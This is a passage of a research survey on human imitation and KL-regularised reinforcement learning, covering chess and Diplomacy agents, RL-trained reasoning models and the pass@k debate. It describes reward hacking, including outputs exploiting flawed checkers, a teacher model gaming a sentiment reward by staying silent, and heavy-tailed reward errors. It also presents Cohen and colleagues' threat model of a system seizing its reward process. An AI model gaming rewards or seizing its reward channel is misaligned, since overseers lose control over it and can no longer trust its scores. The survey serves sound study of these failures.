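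The newest version, Maia-3, comes from *Chessformer* and predicts 57.1% of human moves in a standard test, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 55.9% for the best version of Allie, a model more than four times its size. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) objects that this measure ignores the variety of human choices. A program that varies its moves as people do imitates them better, but it matches their moves less often than one that always plays the most popular move.

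Asking Allie to play at a high rating does not reliably make it play that well. Without search, it fell at least 240 points short of opponents rated 2500. Zhang and colleagues then added search, judging positions only by what Allie had learned from human games. With a fixed amount of search per move, Allie performed at a rating of 2318. When it searched longer in positions where it predicted a person would think longer, it performed at 2528 with the same average amount of search. Across all levels, from beginners to experts, this version was within 49 points of its opponents on average.

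Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, found a similar gap in Maia-3, whose response to the requested rating becomes unreliable above about 2600. Carlson's system takes Maia-3's 16 most likely moves, evaluates them with the chess program Stockfish, and trains a small network to adjust their probabilities. In fast games, this reduced the prediction loss by less than half a percent for players rated 2700 to 2800, but by 18% for those above 3000. A shortage of elite games to learn from explains only part of the problem. When Carlson trained two otherwise identical networks, the one given Stockfish's evaluations had a 10% lower loss at the top level. In Go, search improved predictions of professionals by about 2% and of amateurs hardly at all. The improvement for professionals was just as evident in games from 2014 and 2015, before players could study with superhuman programs.

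Maia-3 places ratings on a scale from 0 to 5000, so a user can request a level of 4000, although the strongest people are rated about 3000. It represents each rating as a blend of a "weak" and a "strong" signal. Training on human games would include blends of up to about 60% strong, but a request for 4000 produces a blend of 80%, and the games contain no examples of how to play at that setting. Since these models already fall short at the highest levels people reach, they are unlikely to play at levels nobody has reached. In mazes, too, return-conditioned models fell back on the demonstrators' usual behaviour when given a target score that nobody had earned.

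The data may also include nonhuman players. Carlson found that chess programs and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules supplied at least 76% of the raw records with ratings above 3000. A model trained on unfiltered games could therefore learn superhuman moves from supposedly human data.

Asking a model to play at a low rating doesn't limit what it could do. Jiao and colleagues recovered strong moves from Maia-2 at low ratings by retraining its last layer. They also had partial success without retraining. In positions where Maia-2 finds the best move at a high rating setting, amplifying internal features related to the relevant threats raised its accuracy at the lowest ratings from 14% to 43%.

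### How far the penalty lets an agent depart

The piKL formula limits how much more likely any move can become. Dividing both sides by τ(a) gives the density ratio, exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z. The numerator is at most exp(highest value/λ). Z is the imitator's average of exp(Q/λ), so it is at least exp(lowest value/λ). Therefore

π(a) / τ(a) ≤ exp(value range / λ).

Diplomacy scores run from 0 to 1, so the range is at most 1. The limit is exp(2), or about 7.4, at λ = 0.5, and exp(10), or about 22,000, at λ = 0.1. If the imitator would make a move once in a million turns, the agent makes it at most about seven times in a million at λ = 0.5, but up to about 2% of the time at λ = 0.1. The KL divergence is at most the logarithm of the limit, which is 2 nats at λ = 0.5 and 10 nats at λ = 0.1.

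This limit depends on the estimated values, unlike a quantilizer's cap. If all available moves have estimated values within 0.1 of each other, no move can become more than 2.7 times as likely at λ = 0.1. The limit is loosest when one move's estimated value is far above the others, even if that estimate is wrong.

The limits multiply from turn to turn, so over 20 turns a sequence of moves can become up to 2 × 10¹⁷ times as likely at λ = 0.5, and 7 × 10⁸⁶ times at λ = 0.1. After the first turn, Diplodocus uses a λ of 0.0001, where the limit for a single turn has more than 4,300 digits, so in practice the penalty rules out almost nothing. The list of up to 30 candidate moves may be a stronger restriction, because an agent can only choose moves on it. The human imitator supplied this list in Jacob and colleagues' agent, but a network trained by self-play supplied it in Diplodocus, so there the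 list no longer tied the agent directly to human play.

The limit set by a given λ depends on the game's scoring scale, so values of λ should be compared across games with care. In Hanabi, where scores go up to 25, λ = 2 is less strict than it looks because it allows a factor of exp(12.5), or about 270,000, for a policy that follows the formula. That setting also kept piKL3's final search close to the agent trained by reinforcement learning rather than to the human imitator.

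The tree search used for chess and Go does not have this limit, because it reverses the direction of the penalty. The reversed penalty is large when the agent neglects moves that people often make, but small when it adopts one that they almost never make. Suppose λ is 0.1 and one move is worth 1 while all the others are worth 0. The best policy under the reversed penalty plays that move about 90% of the time, however rare it is among people.

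Meta's researchers chose λ for strength and compatibility with people, not for safety. Keeping the probability of any 20-turn sequence of orders within a factor of ten of the imitator's would require a λ of about 8.7. No set of orders could then be more than 12% more likely in any turn than under the imitator, which would leave little room to play better than the imitator.

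## Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning on checked answers

The penalties in Meta's game agents kept their play compatible with people. A language model solving a mathematics problem doesn't have to coordinate with anyone, so its developers often use a tiny penalty or none. They give the model problems whose answers a program can check, let it make several attempts at each, and train it to make the successful attempts more probable. The result is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Unlike repeated sampling with a verifier, this training changes the model itself, so that it needs fewer attempts. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets the model solve problems it could not solve before, even with many attempts.

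### From sampled answers to a new policy

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a good example. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek made a preliminary version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to a model that had learned to predict text, without first showing it human-written reasoning to copy.

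In each round of training, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem. A program rewards an answer if it matches the known solution, or if it runs correctly in the case of computer code, and also checks its format. Each reward is then compared with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those in answers with a negative one. The updated model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. This method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

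Suppose the model writes eight answers, and the two correct ones get a reward of 1 while the other six get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer had been correct, its advantage would have been 2.65, so a correct answer counts for more when correct answers are rarer.

Nothing in these rewards encourages a model to reason the way a person would. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For the final model, DeepSeek first trained on thousands of examples of more conversational reasoning, then used reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. It next fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples, including the best of the model's own answers, and finished with more reinforcement learning that also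 rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. The final model was therefore trained by imitation and selection as well as reinforcement learning.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness of this method. If every answer in a group is wrong, each score equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This happens often on hard problems. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, a group of eight answers contains no correct one 43% of the time, and at a success rate of 1% this rises to 92%. Some versions penalise wrong answers even when the whole group fails, which steers the model away from those answers but still provides no correct answer to reinforce.

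### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions given this kind of training, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

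The gap grew during training. In one run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 gradually fell. Six different reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Raising the trained model's temperature to make its answers more varied recovered only a little of what it had lost.

Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions that its base model could already produce. On the two problems where they measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model, the answers resembled those the base model was already likely to give. A model trained instead to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning stayed well ahead of its base model as the number of attempts grew. So small models can learn new ways of solving problems, but in these experiments they learned them from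 a stronger model rather than through their own trial and error.

### Longer training with a moving reference point

Perhaps the training was too short. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The researchers applied a small penalty when the model departed from a reference policy. Whenever progress stalled, they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model, so the penalty no longer pulled the model back towards its starting point. Single-attempt accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on the logic puzzles.

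Yue and colleagues would expect gains on single attempts, so testing their view requires many attempts per question. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested two models from the same NVIDIA series, mostly with thousands of attempts per question. Four of the paper's eight authors had also worked on the long training method, called ProRL. The later model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Both solved another 2,388. Luck can move a rarely solved question into or out of these counts, but it would not produce more than three losses for every gain.

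These totals combine tasks with very different results. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the trained model succeeded 96% of the time with one attempt and the starting model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model scored 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other kinds of puzzle, the earlier NVIDIA model stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested, so the starting model does not strictly limit what the trained model can solve. The limit was also weaker for larger models. One with 14 billion parameters gained the ability to solve 8 questions and lost the ability to solve only 23.

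The starting model in the NVIDIA experiments had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers, so the comparison shows what further reinforcement learning added, but not how much the final model differed from one trained only to imitate people.

Wu and colleagues also trained one model in two ways on the same dataset, once by imitating worked solutions and once by reinforcement learning. On Minerva, the reinforcement learning version solved 41% of problems with one attempt, compared with 36% for the imitation version. With 256 attempts, the imitation version led by 67% to 55%. Training on those problems therefore doesn't have to make a model lose rare solutions.

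### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

Pass@k can also flatter a base model that guesses. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both its answer and its chain of thought are correct. (This is not the team that tested predictions about research ideas.)

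They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning. The base model caught up by the usual measure as attempts increased, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead by the stricter one on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because the base model could not have seen those problems in training. The two models differed little on two easier tests, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, whose physics problems were unlike anything in the training set.

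Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only answers can improve reasoning that nobody checks. Suppose 20% of attempts reason soundly, and that sound attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 10%. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.26. Sound attempts average 0.64 above that and unsound ones 0.16 below, so training favours sound reasoning. But it also rewards unsound attempts that happen to reach the right answer. When the researchers repeated the training, a substantial share of the model's correct answers still contained faulty reasoning late in the run.

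This objection weakens but doesn't refute the case made by Yue and colleagues. They anticipated it and checked by hand the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one set of school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. On AIME problems the figure was 5 of 6, but that sample is too small to support a firm conclusion. The objection applies less to programming, where the base models also overtook the trained ones, because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck. CoT-Pass@K is also limited by its grader, an 8-billion-parameter language model. That model learned from a version of DeepSeek-R1, so its grades may favor the style of reasoning that reinforcement learning produces.

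### How rare solutions get lost

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling pass@256 is weak evidence of whether a model has learned anything new. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its success rate is probably high enough that it would almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 256. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can still make the methods the model already uses most displace others, including methods it needs for other problems.

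In one experiment, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes over the same set of problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average single-attempt accuracy on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The last three quarters of the training therefore brought almost no gain in single-attempt accuracy and caused most of the drop in pass@256. The model learned early on to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

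Yuan and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, penalising each wrong answer. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult tests. A refined version of the method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 2025 AIME, a gain of 3 problems out of 30, and left it almost unchanged on the two harder tests. These results are fairly good evidence that developers can avoid the usual decline, but weaker evidence that training takes a model far beyond its base policy.

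Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces the losses to problems that the base model solves less than 10% of the time but has a fair chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts. Training seldom samples correct answers to these problems, and its updates on easier problems can make those answers even rarer. On a set of olympiad problems, ordinary training raised single-attempt accuracy from 10.2% to 25.1% but lowered pass@256 from 69.1% to 68.3%. When Zhou trained the model to stay close to the base model only on problems that the base model had failed eight times in a row, single-attempt accuracy rose to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%.

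### Short problems as preparation for long ones

A stronger model can supply correct answers that a model never finds by itself. Cai and colleagues sorted problems by how many attempts a model needed, fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems near the limit of its ability, and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. They repeated this cycle three times with each of five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. A few dozen solutions from the stronger model evidently made a large difference, but the method that succeeded combined reinforcement learning with imitation.

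In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models without a teacher. They invented symbolic puzzles in which the model combines two items by a fixed rule. In one puzzle, it adds letters position by position, counting A as 0 and returning to A after Z, so ACZ plus BBC makes BDB. They trained the models only on single operations and tested them on chains of two to five.

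After training, the models reliably solved 22.6% of the chains that the base models had failed in all 128 attempts. The researchers defined "reliably" as a success rate of at least one in eight, but the average on the newly solved chains was about 60%. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the probabilities of getting each step right multiply. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes five in a row only 0.24% of the time, but at 70% per step it succeeds 17% of the time. Measured step accuracy predicted success on whole chains well. The training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had already mastered.

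### How much of the dispute is about words

The same arithmetic has larger effects on longer problems. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, independently of the others. About one attempt in 27,000 succeeds (0.6²⁰). If training makes each step 90% reliable, 12% of attempts succeed.

| Attempts | 60% per step | 90% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 12% |
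| 256 | 0.9% | practically 100% |
| 10,000 | 31% | practically 100% |
| 100,000 | 97% | practically 100% |

Researchers who allow 256 attempts would almost always see the base model fail and the trained one succeed, and would report a new ability, while researchers who allow 100,000 would report that the base model could already solve the problem. They would agree on every number in the table and disagree only about how many attempts a model may need and still count as able to solve a problem. The experiment by Wang and colleagues can be described either way. A model that completes a chain in 0.24% of attempts has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, but a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

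Other parts of the dispute are about facts. One is whether training destroys solutions. So far it usually has, though less when developers choose the problems carefully. It also matters why the base model fails. In the 20-step example, a group of eight attempts contains a success only 0.03% of the time, so the model would have to become reliable on shorter problems first. That can work if the model already gets every kind of step right fairly often. But if one step needs an idea that the model produces once in 100,000 attempts, making the other 19 steps perfect still leaves it with one success in 100,000. The teacher's solutions may have helped Cai and colleagues' models by supplying such ideas.

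Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found further evidence for the sharpening view in a model's internal activity. They examined 13 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model, saved at successive points in its reinforcement learning. They planted arithmetic mistakes in its worked solutions, then trained simple classifiers to detect the mistakes from the model's internal activity. If the model had become better at recognizing mistakes, the classifiers should have scored higher on later versions. For the main type of mistake, their scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 with no trend, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using the same technique, the researchers could easily tell early versions from late ones by their activity at the final answer, but hardly at all by their activity during the reasoning.

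This fits the idea that training changes which answer the model settles on more than how it reasons. But the model changed little overall, with its single-attempt accuracy on school arithmetic rising only from 58.0% to 61.3%. The earliest version examined had already had 200 steps of reinforcement learning, so any earlier change would not show up. Pass@256 also rose slightly, from 94.5% to 96.9%, whereas it fell in Yue and colleagues' experiments. A model can also become more reliable at a step without getting better at recognising mistakes in it.

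### Problems that no person had solved

The pass@k experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and problems with known answers. In 2026, much stronger systems solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The Jacobian conjecture says that if a polynomial map passes a certain simple test, another polynomial map can undo it. By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. Mathematician Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) notes that the counterexample is extremely quick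 to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

These results come close to exceeding people in the most demanding sense, which is doing something people could not do at all. They show that a system that starts by imitating human text can reach solutions that no human had written down. This is evidence against interpreting the small-model studies to mean that such systems can only repeat what people know.

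A new theorem does not refute Yue and colleagues' claim that a trained model finds only solutions its own base model could also reach. Refuting it would require testing the same model before reinforcement learning, with the same tools and number of attempts. A better base model, reinforcement learning and a long search could each have contributed to these discoveries, so neither discovery is evidence for reinforcement learning in particular. Tao's remark rules out blind search, but not a skilled model that proposes many candidates and checks each one. That approach works especially well for finding a counterexample that is quick to verify.

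### Why a nonzero probability is no ceiling

Yue and colleagues treat the base model as an upper bound on what training can achieve, but that bound is meaningful only for a stated number of attempts. A language model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability at each step, so, as Wu and colleagues point out, every text of finite length has some chance of appearing. If a proof depends on ten unexpected tokens, each with a probability of one in a million, the base model produces it less than once in 10⁶⁰ attempts. In practice it would never appear, but its probability is still above zero. Reinforcement learning could therefore, in principle, make any text common, whereas a robot movement missing from the demonstrations starts with a probability of zero.

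Most tests of base models exclude some texts. Yue and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues, and Zhou all sampled with a common setting that drops the least likely tokens at each step, up to 5% of the total probability. A solution that needs one of those tokens would never appear in such a test, however many attempts the researchers allowed, even though the model gives it a positive probability.

The practical limit on this training is whether the model ever succeeds. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts and makes 16 attempts on each of 1,000 occasions, it has only a 1.6% chance of succeeding at least once. But practice on easier problems can raise the success rate, so the model can later learn from problems that were too hard at first.

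The training also sets no fixed limit on how much more probable it can make an answer. If the base policy solves a problem with probability p, training it to always solve that problem makes correct answers 1/p times as probable overall, and the trained model's KL divergence from the base policy is at least ln(1/p). For the 20-step problem, where the base policy gets each step right 60% of the time, correct answers become about 27,000 times as probable and the KL divergence is at least about 10.2 nats.

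GRPO restrains each update. In NVIDIA's version, raising a successful answer's probability more than 40% above its value at the start of the round does not improve the training objective. But fifty rounds of 40% increases would still multiply that probability by 20 million. NVIDIA's penalty for departing from a reference policy does not keep the model near its original policy either, because each reset replaces the reference with a newer one. If the penalty held the model within a factor of ten of each reference policy, four successive references would allow a factor of 10,000. Training makes whatever passes the check more probable, so an answer that exploits a flaw in the checking program can become common in the same way as a correct proof.

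## Holding a reward-seeking model close to an imitator

The usual safeguard against answers that exploit a flawed reward is to charge the model for moving away from its base policy. Training then maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π from π₀),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the base policy, and β (beta) is the price of each nat. The objective has the same form as piKL's in Diplomacy.

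Developers estimate the divergence from the model's own answers, because there are too many possible texts to sum over. For each token in an answer, they take the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under π to its probability under π₀. They then add up these logarithms to get the estimate for that answer. A token whose probability rose from 5% under π₀ to 50% under π, for example, adds ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

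Developers hope the model will get better at its task while still rarely doing things people would almost never do. A base policy that learned from people gives such behaviour a tiny probability, so the penalty for adopting it is large. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a text with zero probability under the base policy stays impossible, though language models seldom assign a probability of exactly zero.

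### How developers use the penalty now

Not all cutting-edge language models are now held close to a predictive base policy in this way, though *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) said that all of them were. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) still describes the penalty as ubiquitous, but *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength varies by subject, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, drops the penalty. *ARMOR* (2026) calls the penalty the standard defence against over-optimisation, but uses DAPO as its main point of comparison.

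*Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, was trained without the penalty because a second model would not fit in the memory of its developers' two processors. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model for catalyst research, keeps the penalty, partly to prevent "exploitative outputs". According to *Scaling Up RL*, the case for removing the penalty applies mostly to models that were not fine-tuned before reinforcement learning.

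Other methods keep a penalty but measure it from a model other than the imitator. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, measures it from the recent version of the model that wrote the training answers. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports experiments in which GRPO collapsed without a similar penalty when rewards were sparse. Such a penalty steadies each update but, like NVIDIA's resets of the reference policy, doesn't hold the model near an imitator of people.

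Even a penalty measured from the base policy may not have its intended effect. Shah and colleagues show that GRPO's usual implementation updates the model in a somewhat different direction from the one that would optimise the objective. Another version, which puts the logarithms in the training loss, has no effect on average and made training unstable at several values of β. Subtracting the logarithms from the reward does optimise the intended objective, and models trained that way did better on mathematics and on science questions unlike their training problems.

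### What a limit on KL divergence allows

Suppose the penalty works as intended and the total divergence stays below K nats. To find out how common a behaviour can become, sort all texts into those that show it and those that don't. Merging outcomes into groups can lower a KL divergence but never raise it. (This is the data-processing inequality, which Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, uses to prove the KL limit for best-of-n.) If the behaviour has probability p under the base policy and a under the new one, then

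a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − p)] ≤ K.

A policy can reach this limit exactly, but only by making every text that shows the behaviour more likely by one factor and every other text less likely by another.

Take a behaviour that occurs once in a million texts, so that ln(1/p) is 13.82 and 1 − p is practically 1. The left side becomes

13.82a + a ln a + (1 − a) ln(1 − a).

Raising the behaviour's probability from one in a million to a = 0.5 gives a KL divergence of 6.91 − 0.69 = 6.22 nats. At a = 0.478 the divergence is 6.60 − 0.69 = 5.91 nats, which is also the KL limit for best-of-1,000. A policy within this limit can therefore raise the probability to about 48%. Best-of-1,000 can raise it only to one in a thousand, because it can make any output at most 1,000 times as likely.

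The difference is larger still for rarer behaviour:

| Probability under the base policy | Best-of-1,000, at most | Any policy within 5.91 nats, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 90% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 48% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 32% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion | 23% |

Best-of-1,000 sacrifices very little of the possible score gain for this protection. If scores under the base policy follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, Mroueh's results imply that no policy within K nats of the base policy can raise the average score by more than σ√(2K). At 5.91 nats, this limit is 3.44σ. The best of 1,000 draws averages 3.24σ above the mean, or 94% of the limit.

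The 48% is a worst case, and a model in training will approach it only if the behaviour earns enough reward to outweigh the penalty. Under piKL's formula, rewards between 0 and 1 can make a text at most exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under the imitator. *Target Policy Optimization* uses β values of 0.04, which would allow a factor of 72 billion, and 0.001, which would set no practical limit. Some developers also average the penalty over an answer's tokens, as in *CatalyticMLLM*. For a 500-token answer, that has the same effect as dividing β by 500.

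### Near the imitator but far from the people

All these limits are relative to the base policy. Cohen and colleagues show that a model can stay near an imitator and still do something the people being imitated never do. Their example involves a single yes-or-no action. The people never take it, but the imitator and the model trained on a reward each take it 1% of the time.

The model's divergence from the imitator is zero. The people's divergence from the imitator is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, so the imitator is excellent by the usual measure. But the model's divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes does something they never do. The example works with any positive number in place of 1%.

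Imitation training lowers the divergence of people's behaviour from the imitator's, averaged over the things people do. It therefore penalises the imitator heavily for ruling out something people do, but hardly at all for leaving a little probability on something they never do. A reward-seeking model can then find these behaviours that people never show and make them more likely.

### Why more human data may not help

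The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues shows that in new situations the leftover probability need not vanish as the imitator sees more of what people do, even for an ideal reasoner. Their imitator's prediction is a weighted average of the predictions of every computer program that could describe the demonstrators' behaviour. A program's starting weight halves with each extra bit of length, and the program gains weight when it predicts the recorded actions well.

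The argument concerns some event E that has never happened before:

1. Take any program that has predicted people well so far. Write a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens, and from then on predicts whatever actions would earn nearly the most reward.
2. The twin needs extra code to recognise E, compute the reward and search for high-scoring actions. If this takes D bits, the twin's starting weight is at least 2⁻ᴰ times the original's.
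3. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio of their weights.
4. When E does happen, the twins together hold at least 2⁻ᴰ of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any course of action at least 2⁻ᴰ times the probability that a reward-maximiser would give it.
5. A model that turns into a reward-maximiser at that moment has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most D × ln 2, or about 0.69 nats per bit. This one payment covers everything it does afterwards.

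This bound does not depend on how much human data there is or on whether the people have good character. The model can also behave exactly like the imitator until E happens, which adds nothing to the divergence between them.

More data uses up some of the simple events, but very slowly. A system's millionth step, for example, happens only once and takes little code to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers have enormous datasets but still encounter road conditions that nobody had recorded.

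The theorem is alarming only if near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues think it often would be, because a capable enough system could secure its reward by taking control of the process that assigns it. The bound also matters less when D is large. A limit of 20 nats is about 29 bits, less than four characters of ordinary computer text, and code for a reward function and a search would probably be much longer. But if the limit applies separately to each answer, 1,000 answers allow a total of 20,000 nats, or about 29,000 bits.

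Real networks may also be less uncertain in unfamiliar situations than this ideal imitator. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022), Rudner, Lu and colleagues trained networks to imitate experts at tasks such as opening a door with a simulated hand. The networks became more certain in situations far from the demonstrations. The penalty for departing from an overconfident imitator is very large, so it pushes the model towards bad actions that the imitator rates as highly likely. Rudner and colleagues got much better results from an imitator that grows less certain away from its data. That solves their problem, but it also gives a reward-seeker the leeway that worries Cohen and colleagues. These networks chose continuous movements, so the results are only indirect evidence about language models.

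### A teacher who learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B, trained only to predict text. They had it play a student in a conversation and trained a second system, based on the same model, to play the teacher. After each student reply, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a small sentiment model rated the reply. The conversation ended after 256 tokens, so shorter turns left room for more rewards.

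The researchers first tried an ordinary penalty. Either the teacher found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the teacher learned nothing. They switched to a design that caps the teacher's total divergence from Mixtral, and trained three teachers with a cap of 20 nats and four with a cap of 10. They discarded one of the four because it had not learned to get much reward.

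The teachers learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and a conversation can fit many more turns when they are empty. With 20 nats, the teacher could get both sides to stay silent and also switch from double to single line spacing, which made room for more turns. With 10 nats, it got this silence only part of the time. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred plain Mixtral to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

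Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. Once the transcript contained several empty turns, Mixtral predicted more of them, so staying silent added very little divergence. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation without raising the limit on total divergence, the average divergence per token fell, but the 10-nat teacher was silent about as often as before and the 20-nat teacher more often. They advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

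If a model always follows a strategy while diverging from the base policy by only 10 nats, that strategy must have a probability of at least 1 in 22,000 under the base policy. Cohen and colleagues did not count real conversations, but they doubt that even one in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, Mixtral gives this behaviour a higher probability than it has among people, and the reward-seeker exploited the difference.

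The experiment supports one step of the argument better than the others. It shows that an imitator can leave enough probability on a simple, unhuman behaviour for a reward-seeker to adopt it while staying fairly close to the imitator. It does not show that high-reward behaviour is generally simple, since silence would be simple whatever the reward was. It also used only one base model, so it did not test the claim that more human data would fail to help. And language models tend to continue any pattern in front of them, which may explain, without assuming ideal reasoning, why the model could stay silent without moving far from the imitator.

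### Rewards with extreme errors

The theorem holds even for a reward that runs from 0 to 1. A different problem can arise when the reward has no upper limit. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as the sum of an answer's true quality and an error, and study what happens if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

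Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, so that errors above 1,000 occur in one of every billion answers from the imitator. A model that produces such answers 1% of the time raises its average reward by at least 10, yet diverges from the imitator by only 0.15 nats. Producing errors above a million once in 100,000 answers also adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. The rest of the model's answers are practically the same as before, so their true quality hardly changes. If the chance of an error above t were e⁻ᵗ instead, either change would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

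Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward there are policies with an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The proof does not show that training would find these policies. With an ordinary penalty on the divergence, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow very large. They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap on the divergence, and expect it to leave the model hardly better than its base policy.

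They then measured two openly available reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens roughly followed a bell curve, and so did the larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring strings found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was extremely improbable. Using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence from the imitator and raise the average reward by about 0.02. These models' rewards therefore look light-tailed, although the search covered a minute fraction of possible strings and the measurements were of the rewards, not of the errors in them.

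Designers can rule out the problem by bounding the reward, and the right-or-wrong scores used in mathematics are already bounded. For other tasks, a bound can introduce an error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system whose profits are clipped, so that it receives the same reward for every loss beyond the limit.

### What the penalty does well

The outcome is much better when the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if such errors are also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, true quality rises without limit as the penalty gets weaker. A high score is then still good evidence of a good answer.

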